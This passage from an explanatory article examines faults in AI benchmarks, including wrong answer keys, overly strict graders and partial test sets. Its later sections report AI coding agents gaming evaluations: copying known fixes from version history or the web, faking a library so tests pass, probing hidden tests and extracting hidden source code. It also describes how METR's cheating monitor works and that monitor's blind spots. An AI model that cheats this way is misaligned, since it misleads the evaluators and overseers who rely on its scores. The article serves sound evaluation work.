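The totals are similar, but they measure different things and may not cover the same tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's figure is also less certain for SWE-Bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified, because they had no set of sound Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms. Still, these results suggest that the problem OpenAI reported is real.

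Scale AI's repairs are some of the best evidence that the instructions caused many of the failures. In one task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to report the folder name, `Sample.app`, but the hidden test required `Sample`. No system had solved the task before Scale AI added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. All five systems that it tested afterward solved it. A group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions included 18 that no system had solved in the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18.

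There is some disagreement about how best to repair an overly strict test. Dan and colleagues added the missing requirement to the instructions and never changed a hidden test to match them. They then had an engineer who hadn't seen the original task write a solution from the new instructions alone. If that solution failed the hidden tests, they didn't use the repair. They discarded tasks where stating the requirement would have given away the solution.

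The alternative to adding detail to the instructions is to loosen the test, as Aggarwal and Hu did, but a looser test can accept wrong patches. One of their tests accepts any absolute file path containing the word `pylint`, including paths that the issue gives no reason to use. Adding a detail to the instructions also has a drawback, because the agent no longer has to work it out.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and each of the 642 has been solved by at least one system. The difference between 80.3% and 99.4% does not measure the effect of the repairs, because the scores come from different models and Scale AI removed 89 tasks. But the result suggests that few of the strongest models' remaining failures on the original benchmark were due to a lack of ability.

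Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the original benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, still ranks models by their old scores on the 731 tasks and does not mention OpenAI's audit.

### OpenAI's interest in the outcome

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, and critics questioned its timing. The SWE-Bench Pro audit is dated 8 July 2026, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the next day. An article on the Chinese portal Sina, *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), accused OpenAI of a double standard for promoting a benchmark and then rejecting it just after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI.

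OpenAI stood to gain if people stopped using SWE-Bench Pro. In Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. The model's overall score rose from 65 to 76 when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another benchmark, according to The Decoder. However, Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, several weeks before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied solutions.

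OpenAI's part in both benchmarks also complicates the accusation. It had selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only five months earlier, so both audits exposed its own mistakes. The strongest support for OpenAI's findings comes from Scale AI, which had good reason to defend its benchmark but repaired or removed a similar number of tasks for similar faults.

A better reason for caution is that OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified problems that its own model had failed. This creates the same bias as METR's review of failed runs, so rescoring every model without the 82 faulty problems could favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI published no rescored results, so it gained no such advantage.

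In July, OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and advised developers to examine results on it carefully. This time it didn't recommend a replacement, but called for experienced programmers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, so that the tests would no longer come from existing pull requests.

Hand-written benchmarks will take time to produce, and they can have faults too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that leaderboards publish their audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Such scores can already be calculated for SWE-bench Verified. On average, the top 30 submissions solve 88% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu did not flag and 31% of those they flagged.

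## Wrong answer keys and graders that read too literally

In many evaluations, the harness compares the model's final answer with an answer key instead of running software tests. This comparison can mark a right answer wrong in three ways.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert questions, had a wrong answer key. The question is about speculative decoding, in which a "draft" model proposes tokens and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The model being tested has to give the expected acceptance rate when the draft and target are the same model. The target accepts a token with probability min(1, *P*_target/*P*_draft), which is exactly 1 when the two probabilities are equal, but the key was "less than 1". *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the key to 1 and found that the question's author had confused the theory with small numerical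 differences between programs on a graphics processor.

A question can also have more than one defensible answer. Another HLE question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of terrestrial matter, and the keyed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, objected that people have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published figures for noble gases in terrestrial matter leave it out. Someone who assumed the question meant naturally occurring gases would answer radon.

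A grader can require a format or precision that the question didn't specify. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, where the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

If the answer key or the grader is wrong, the evaluator can fix it and regrade the saved answers. Ambiguous questions are harder to fix because, although the evaluator can accept every valid answer, rewording a question requires new runs.

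### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent gets the code from a published paper and has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and published a score of 42%.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in a scaffold that used Claude Code, and that the grader was rejecting correct answers. The team spent three days checking his results. Sayash Kapoor, who co-leads the project, described the findings in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025). Princeton's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, confirms all three scores.

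| Scaffold and grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, after manual grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The task counts in the table are worked out from the percentages and from Kapoor's statement that the agent still failed two tasks.

Anthropic's account gives only the first and last scores, but the middle one lets us split the 53-point increase into 35.6 points from the change of scaffold and 17.7 from the corrections. Of those 17.7 points, 1.8 came from removing a task that nobody could complete any more because the paper's dataset was no longer online, and the other 15.9 came from regrading answers. Kapoor counts eight regraded tasks, although the scores correspond to a net gain of only seven passes.

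This split depends on the order of the changes. The HAL team regraded the Claude Code run but not the CORE-Agent run, which may also have had correct answers marked wrong. If that happened on all eight misgraded tasks, CORE-Agent's corrected score would be 61% and the scaffold's effect would shrink to 34 points. If it happened on none, the effect would be 52 points, so the scaffold made a large difference either way.

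Claude Code raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62%, but Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with it, scoring 42% compared with 51% with CORE-Agent. Kapoor isn't sure why, but one of his guesses is that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code.

The grader rejected these decimals because of a rule that was meant to be lenient. The benchmark's developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth result should fall. For three results with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula gives *x̄* ± 4.97*s*. If the runs gave 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, the grader would accept anything from about 0.77 to 0.87. But if the code gave 96.124991 every time, *s* would be zero and the grader would accept only that number. The grader was therefore strictest on the papers whose results were easiest to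 reproduce. A minimum tolerance would have prevented this, as would telling the agent how many decimals to give.

Other correct answers failed because a task had a second valid reading, or because the agent used a slightly different method than the developers expected. Nobody noticed these problems when the developers built the benchmark, because the best agents scored only about 20% and rarely got far enough to expose them.

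The leaderboard now lists the result as "77.78% (95.5% w/ manual validation)", and a note above the table mentions the new scaffold and the grading errors. Showing both numbers makes the correction clear. However, no other row has a manually graded score, so the fair comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, which is still at 62.2%, uses the 77.78% score rather than the 95.5%.

The HAL team also has a private set of tasks from other papers, which it had planned to use once an agent passed 80%. Results on those tasks would show how well the agent does on papers that were not part of this regrading.

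### The FrontierMath correction

CORE-Bench's grader was too strict about numbers that vary or need rounding. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems, avoids this by requiring exact answers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which describes writing problems for FrontierMath, explains that each answer had to be a single exact number of at least about 20 digits, so that nobody would need to check a proof.

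Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a slightly looser rule. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, which is often an integer or a symbolic expression. The prompt states the type of answer required and the function's 30-second time limit.

A model is very unlikely to pass by guessing a 20-digit number. But if a calculation error made the answer key wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will fail.

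In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but had people review the problems before publishing a corrected version on 12 June.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
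| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). Tier 4 had a slightly lower share of faulty problems (38%), but Epoch AI removed more of them, perhaps because research-level problems are harder to repair.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The newsletter doesn't give both old and new scores for any model, so it doesn't show how much any one model gained. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI has also retested some older models, including recent Claude Opus models.

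An older result suggests how much the faulty problems could lower a score. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system of that name set a Tier 4 record in May by solving 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI leaves its two public problems out of that count. If no system could pass any of the 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, only 29 to 31 of the 48 were passable, depending on whether the public problems were among the faulty ones. The system would then have solved 74% to 79% of the passable problems.

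This estimate is rough because a system can sometimes pass a faulty problem, for example by guessing a missing assumption. Still, part of the rise from 48% in May to Claude Fable 5's 88% in June comes from the corrected problems, so the rise doesn't measure one month of progress.

### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a FrontierMath key is wrong. The dispute over HLE has been harder to settle. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark as a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

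In July 2025, FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with its literature-search agent Crow and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers (FutureHouse's own figure was 29%) and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

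FutureHouse blamed how the organisers collected the questions. The organisers accepted a question only if frontier models got it wrong, and reviewers didn't have to verify the author's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

A filter like this concentrates wrong keys, because a model that knows the right answer will appear to fail. Let *e* be the share of submitted questions with wrong keys, and *a* the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. If the models never match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the accepted questions is:

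*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys and the models can answer 80% of the others. A filter that removes questions the models answer in agreement with the key will remove most of the sound questions and keep all the faulty ones, so 21% of the accepted questions will have wrong keys. Careful review after filtering is therefore much more important than the 5% error rate suggests.

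The maintainers responded with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues describe this rate as normal for benchmarks at this level. They add that it rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for flagging a question, though the two reviews also covered different sets of questions.

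Both figures count disagreements with the answer key, and some of these may not be errors in the key, because experts and published papers can also be wrong. But even the maintainers' figure is high for a benchmark meant to measure the best models. If 18% of the keys were wrong, a perfect model would score about 82% on those questions.

Scale AI had already offered rewards for reports of major errors in a cleaned-up version of the exam. FutureHouse later released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The maintainers also introduced HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating.

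Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba carried out a broader revision of all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which isn't used in grading. They tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and the table shows results for five of the models.

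| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

"Changed questions" are those where the question or the answer changed. Their share of the test can be estimated from the scores, since the other questions should contribute almost nothing to the gain. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed questions, which implies that about 26% of the text-only questions needed a revision that could affect the score. The scores of four other models give almost the same figure. By comparison, Zhai and colleagues revised 46% of all questions in some way.

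The models kept the same order after the revision, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The revised keys may also contain mistakes. Experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues used frontier models to look for faults and suggest repairs. A mistake that several models share could therefore have influenced a new key, and those models would then score too high. The correction to the speculative decoding question is also debatable. On real hardware, the acceptance rate could fall slightly below 1, so the original key is defensible if the question was about practice rather than theory.

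### Why key errors matter most near the top

Wrong keys, like broken tasks, cost a strong model more points than a weak one. Let *ε* be the share of wrong keys, *a* the share of questions that the model truly answers correctly, and *m* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Its expected score is:

(1 − *ε*)*a* + *εm*

The table assumes that 5% of the keys are wrong and that the model never matches one of them.

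| True accuracy | Expected score | Share of recorded failures that are spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 2% |
| 60% | 57.0% | 7% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

About one in 50 of the 30% model's failures is a correct answer that was marked wrong, compared with nearly one in three for the 90% model. A benchmark can therefore need its most thorough audit when models have almost solved it.

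If an audit finds that 25 of a test's 500 answer keys are wrong, a score above 95% needs an explanation. A model that scores 97% has matched 485 keys, including at least 10 that the audit marked wrong. It may have seen the keys in training, or it may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote them, for instance by repeating an error from a popular textbook. The audit may also have marked some correct keys as wrong. The evaluator can start by reading the model's reasoning on the questions where it matched a key marked wrong. A shared mistake usually appears as a plausible wrong step, whereas a model that has memorised the key may give an answer that doesn't follow from its own working.

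The explanation for a match with a wrong answer key also depends on the type of answer. Two people can easily choose the same wrong option out of four by luck, but not the same wrong 20-digit number. On a test like FrontierMath, even one match with a wrong key would be strong evidence of a leak or of the same calculation error.

### Exact matching, model graders and people

Even when the answer key is correct, evaluators must choose how to compare it with the model's answer. Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it marks an equivalent answer wrong if it is written differently from the key, such as 2\*sqrt(3) instead of 2√3. It works best when the prompt specifies the answer format, as in FrontierMath.

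Many HLE questions have short answers that can be phrased in different ways, so Phan and colleagues had a language model, o3-mini, compare each answer with the key. This is easier than answering the question, but it still requires enough knowledge to recognise when two expressions mean the same thing. The grader can also be too lenient, for example by accepting a reply that mentions the right answer among several others. Two model graders can disagree, so changing the grader may change the scores and even the ranking.

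Zhai and colleagues also used a model to compare answers during their audit, but they included "Uncertain" as a third possible verdict and didn't treat the model's verdicts as final. Other evaluators could add this option and have a person check the answers marked "Uncertain".

A better grader can solve only part of the problem, because no grader can reliably give correct scores when the answer key is wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) describes a review in which experts regraded models' answers on six physics benchmarks. Grader errors were the main problem on two of them, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, but faults in the benchmarks themselves made up 63% of all the error cases the experts audited.

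On one of the six benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged over 87% on the questions that remained after the audit, compared with a reported 32% on the whole benchmark. These scores cover different questions, so the audit and regrading may not explain the whole difference.

People can assess work that has no answer key. In First Proof, anonymous specialists judged four AI systems' answers to ten research-level mathematics problems, according to Nature. Such grading takes so much expert time that these tests have to be small, while software can grade hundreds of FrontierMath answers. Experts also disagree, as the HLE reviews showed, so one person's verdict isn't always reliable.

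An evaluator can combine the three methods by using exact matching first, giving the mismatches to a model, and having people check the answers that remain in doubt. Kapoor reports that automatic grading was good enough for about the first 80% of CORE-Bench, but that the last 20% needed manual grading. As with broken tasks, people should also check a sample of the passes.

Evaluators can test the grader before they run any models by giving it correct answers in several formats and with different rounding, along with some answers that are close but wrong. This test would probably have exposed the zero-width intervals in CORE-Bench.

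Once the runs are finished, the most useful answers to check by hand are those where several models agree with each other but not with the key. High confidence in an answer marked wrong is another sign that the key may be faulty. HLE asks models to state how confident they are, and on the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, so much of the apparent overconfidence came from faulty questions and keys.

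## Detecting passes that were not earned

Evaluators tend to investigate failures but not passes, even though an unearned pass distorts a score as much as a spurious failure does. The harness may expose the answer to the agent, as when o1-preview passed a broken hacking challenge by using a misconfigured part of the testing infrastructure. The grader may accept empty or partial work, or the agent may produce exactly what the grader checks for without doing the task.

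### Answers within the agent's reach

A score that suddenly rises on only one benchmark is a good reason to read the successful runs. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the model developer Poolside, describes a coding model in training whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The containers still held each project's full version history, including the change that fixed the bug, and the agent was searching that history for the solution. Poolside removed the history, but a sample of later runs contained more exploits.

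SWE-Bench Pro is especially vulnerable to unearned passes because its tasks come from problems that programmers have already solved in public. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had found Claude models reading the fixes in SWE-Bench Pro's containers.

A month later Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and a coding model called Composer, measured the effect on scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its Max setting. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved the known fix rather than working it out. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the version history in 9%.

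Jain doesn't say how often the auditor was wrong, but Cursor tested the effect directly. It removed the version history and blocked network access except to the package registries that programmers install libraries from. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor ran the same test on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark.

| Model | Change on SWE-Bench Pro (points) | Change on SWE-bench Multilingual (points) |
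|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | −14.1 | −9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | −20.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes were retrieved, those passes contributed about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks but looked up the answer anyway. Dan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with another frontier model, which had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%).

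The leak also distorted the comparison between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 Max was 14.8 points ahead of Opus 4.6 Max with open access, but only 6.0 points ahead with closed access. More than half of the apparent progress came from looking up fixes or other uses of open access.

These figures depend on Cursor's setup. Its containers predated a fix that removes later history from SWE-bench's images, and agents tried to cheat more often when prompted to keep working without stopping. Cursor also promotes its own benchmark, built from non-public code, so it benefits when people distrust public ones. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so the result is harder to dismiss as marketing.

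Other evaluators may not close these leaks. CAIS removed the history and blocked GitHub in its own runs of SWE-Bench Pro, but warned that the official containers might remain unpatched. A published SWE-Bench Pro score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what the agent could access.

### Whether closing access also removed legitimate help

Some of the drop could come from losing ordinary help that programmers also use. Cursor blocked documentation as well as fixes, and it removed the older history, which can explain why the code is written as it is. But the same restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than a point on both benchmarks, which suggests that these tasks require little outside help. Claude Opus 5 also solved nearly all of Scale AI's repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with network access only to the model itself.

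Opus 4.8 may use documentation better than Opus 4.6 does, so closing access may still have removed some legitimate help. Jain reports only total scores, but a comparison of individual tasks would help show how much. If nearly all the lost passes came from runs in which the agent had retrieved the fix, closing access removed little legitimate help.

Such a comparison also has to allow for chance. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Random variation should change about as many results in each direction, so perhaps 15 of the 186 lost passes were due to chance.

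Even when agents have no network access, a score can include unearned passes, because a model may remember a fix from its training data. Blocking the network can also lead to new kinds of cheating. In Scale AI's evaluation, some agents couldn't download a library they needed, so they made a fake version outside their patch, and the tests passed. Scale AI caught these cases by applying each patch to a fresh container and grading it there.

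According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the company began in August 2026 to check successful runs for cheating and score the offending ones zero. It had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents with DeepSWE, which it has since replaced as well.

For Terminal-Bench, a language model reads every passing run and judges what the agent obtained, not which sites it visited. The agent may install packages and read documentation. It may also search for the solution, provided it finds nothing and solves the task itself. If it retrieves the solution or the expected output, the run scores zero, even if the agent also did real work.

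This rule allows legitimate help, but it makes the score depend on the judge's accuracy. It can also deny credit for tasks the agent could have solved unaided. Opus 4.8 often solved such tasks once Cursor closed access. Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts that passed but were then scored zero for cheating, so readers can see how much the rule affects each score.

### Graders that credit empty or partial work

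Zhu and colleagues created a checklist for finding faults in agentic benchmarks. It covers whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and whether a pass from the grader means the agent succeeded. It also covers what the developers disclose about remaining weaknesses. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

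One of the ten was TAU-bench, where an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks. In those tasks, the customer wants something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader scores doing nothing the same as a correct refusal.

The 38% that an agent scores on this test by doing nothing is more useful as a baseline than as a deduction from every agent's score. An agent that scores 40% has done barely better than the baseline. Deducting 38 points from every score would be a mistake, because a good agent earns those points by refusing for the right reason. A real agent's score could be too high by anywhere from 0 to 38 points, and someone has to read the runs to find out how much.

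Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of the error for several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Fault | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs) | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100 too high |
| TAU-bench Airline | Doing nothing counts as a refusal | 38 too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looks for a command without checking that it ran | 32.5 too high |
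| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests vary too few properties of the input | 31 too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts some empty replies and answers with irrelevant extras | 1.4 to 5.2 too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 too low |

The figures for SWE-Lancer and TAU-bench show what an agent could score without doing any of the work. Those for KernelBench and OSWorld come from checking the results of real systems, so they are better estimates of how wrong published scores were.

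A task that agents always pass deserves as much suspicion as one they always fail. In CVE-Bench, the researchers found a second fault because agents consistently passed one type of attack in trial runs. The agents had a shortcut to the server that was supposed to show whether the attack had worked. Closing the shortcut lowered their success rate by 10%.

There has been some progress on repairs. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the checklist, describes a revised version of the cyber benchmark. The checklist's repository, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, offers patches for OSWorld and for the empty-response problem in TAU-bench, but these don't fix the copies that other evaluators download.

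According to Future AGI, which sells AI evaluation tools, the original TAU-bench repository now has a warning that its tasks "are not updated" and a pointer to a successor. The latest successor has more than 75 task fixes, which remove incorrect expected actions, clarify instructions and correct impossible constraints. The description of these fixes doesn't mention the credit for empty responses. Princeton's page *Benchmark* describes a cleaned set of 26 of the 50 airline tasks, which leaves out tasks with wrong answer keys or unclear descriptions. Evaluators who use either version should still test whether an agent that does nothing passes any tasks.

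Running such an agent takes little effort, but it catches only the crudest faults. On Scale AI's repaired SWE-Bench Pro, an empty patch fails all 642 tasks and the reference solution passes them all. Yet *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong solutions that pass on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One was supposed to rewrite any database query but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. OpenAI's audit of the original benchmark had already found tests with low coverage.

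The 23% is the share of sampled tasks where a wrong solution can pass, not the share of published passes that are wrong. When *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* checked 142 actual passes from eight entries on Terminal-Bench 2, it confirmed only four (2.8%) as unearned. The two rates come from different benchmarks and aren't directly comparable, but agents don't necessarily exploit every weakness researchers can find.

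### METR's monitor and human review

Closing leaks and strengthening tests reduce unearned passes, but evaluators also need to find those that remain. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark designed to provoke cheating on programming problems, compares several detection methods: extra tests hidden from the agent, language models as judges, checks for edited test files, and human review. It finds that the suitable method depends on whether evaluators want to limit the error in a score or catch every case.

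When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitor based on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. Human reviewers confirmed 14 of those, which METR scored as failures. Using the monitor alone would have disqualified the other 13 runs, which METR considered acceptable.

METR also tested the monitor on known cases of cheating by other models, and it caught 95% of them. If it did equally well on the new model, it probably missed only about one case. But the test included only known cases, so the monitor may do worse on kinds of cheating that nobody has seen before.

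The 14 runs were less than 4% of the total, but counting them as successes would have raised the 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that the difference didn't affect its risk assessment for this model.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating mattered far more when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in its usual scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

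METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, compared with about 1.4 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

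Each rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated makes a different assumption about how it would have done otherwise. Counting the runs as failures, which is METR's standard method, assumes that the model would have failed every time. This was clearly wrong for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It would have scored about 32% if its retrieved fixes had been counted as failures, but it scored 73% when it could no longer look them up.

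Discarding the runs assumes that honest attempts would have gone about as well as the model's other attempts at tasks of similar length. If the model cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard, the remaining runs overrepresent easy tasks and the estimate is too high. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

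Counting the runs as successes assumes the model could have solved all of those tasks honestly. The resulting estimate is also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. When a model passes nearly everything, the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the longest tasks, and a few results can move that point a long way.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Even 11.3 hours isn't a strict lower bound, because any cheating METR missed still counts as success. METR also thinks scaffold prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different horizon from the same model and rule.

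A more informative approach is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as Cursor did. The new runs show what the model can do when it has to solve the tasks. But this works only for loopholes the evaluator has found, and a capable model may find others.

Without a reliable horizon, METR based its risk assessment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. This evidence is weaker than a measurement by METR would be, because OpenAI supplied the scores and cheating could have inflated them too.

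OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, because METR had used confidential information. METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had shared incidents from its own monitoring. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that passes were earned, unless the evaluator also knows how much cheating the monitor misses.

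## Recomputing scores reported on part of a test set

When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it lost its data for several long tasks. Many published scores leave out tasks for more ordinary reasons. Some tasks won't run on the evaluator's machines or need network access that the evaluator blocks, and others cost too much, especially when a person has to judge each result. The evaluator then reports the share of the remaining tasks that the model passed, and readers often mistake this for a score on the whole benchmark.

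### The range a partial score allows

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks, the evaluator ran *n* of them, and the model passed a share *s* of those. It therefore passed *s·n* tasks, and its results on the other *N* − *n* are unknown. At worst it would fail them all and at best it would pass them all, so its score on the full set lies between:

*s·n*/*N* and (*s·n* + *N* − *n*)/*N*

The width of this range is (*N* − *n*)/*N*, the share of tasks left out. The score falls by *s*(*N* − *n*)/*N* in the worst case and rises by (1 − *s*)(*N* − *n*)/*N* in the best case, so a score above 50% can fall further than it can rise. If the evaluator leaves out 5% of the tasks, a reported score of 90% could be anywhere from 85.5% to 90.5% on the full set.

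Treating a partial score as a full-set score assumes that the model would pass the omitted tasks at the same rate as the others. That's often reasonable, but nobody has measured it. The range accounts only for the omitted tasks, so chance and grading errors add to the uncertainty. It doesn't apply to tasks that an audit has found faulty, because those shouldn't count towards *N*.

### GPT-5's lead on SWE-bench Verified

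OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and called it state of the art on coding benchmarks, with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) says in a footnote that this score omits 23 of the 500 problems because they couldn't run on OpenAI's infrastructure. A chart caption in the same post says more specifically that the solutions to these problems didn't pass reliably there.

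Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 problems. Its *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) also warns that OpenAI's scores come from a subset of 477. The table shows how GPT-5's 0.4-point lead depends on the 23 missing problems.

| GPT-5's results on the 23 omitted problems | Passes out of 500 | Full-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails them all | 357.3 | 71.5% |
| Passes 15.2 (66%) | 372.5 | 74.5%, level with Claude Opus 4.1 |
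| Passes 17.2 (74.9%, the same rate as the rest) | 374.5 | 74.9% |
| Passes them all | 380.3 | 76.1% |

The pass counts are fractional because no whole number of passes out of 477 rounds to 74.9%. The score is presumably an average over several runs.

GPT-5 would have kept its lead if it had passed at least 16 of the 23 problems. That was quite possible, but OpenAI had no result showing that it did. Even on the full set, a lead of 0.4 points would have been weak evidence that GPT-5 was better, since repeated runs of the same agent on this benchmark can differ by several points.

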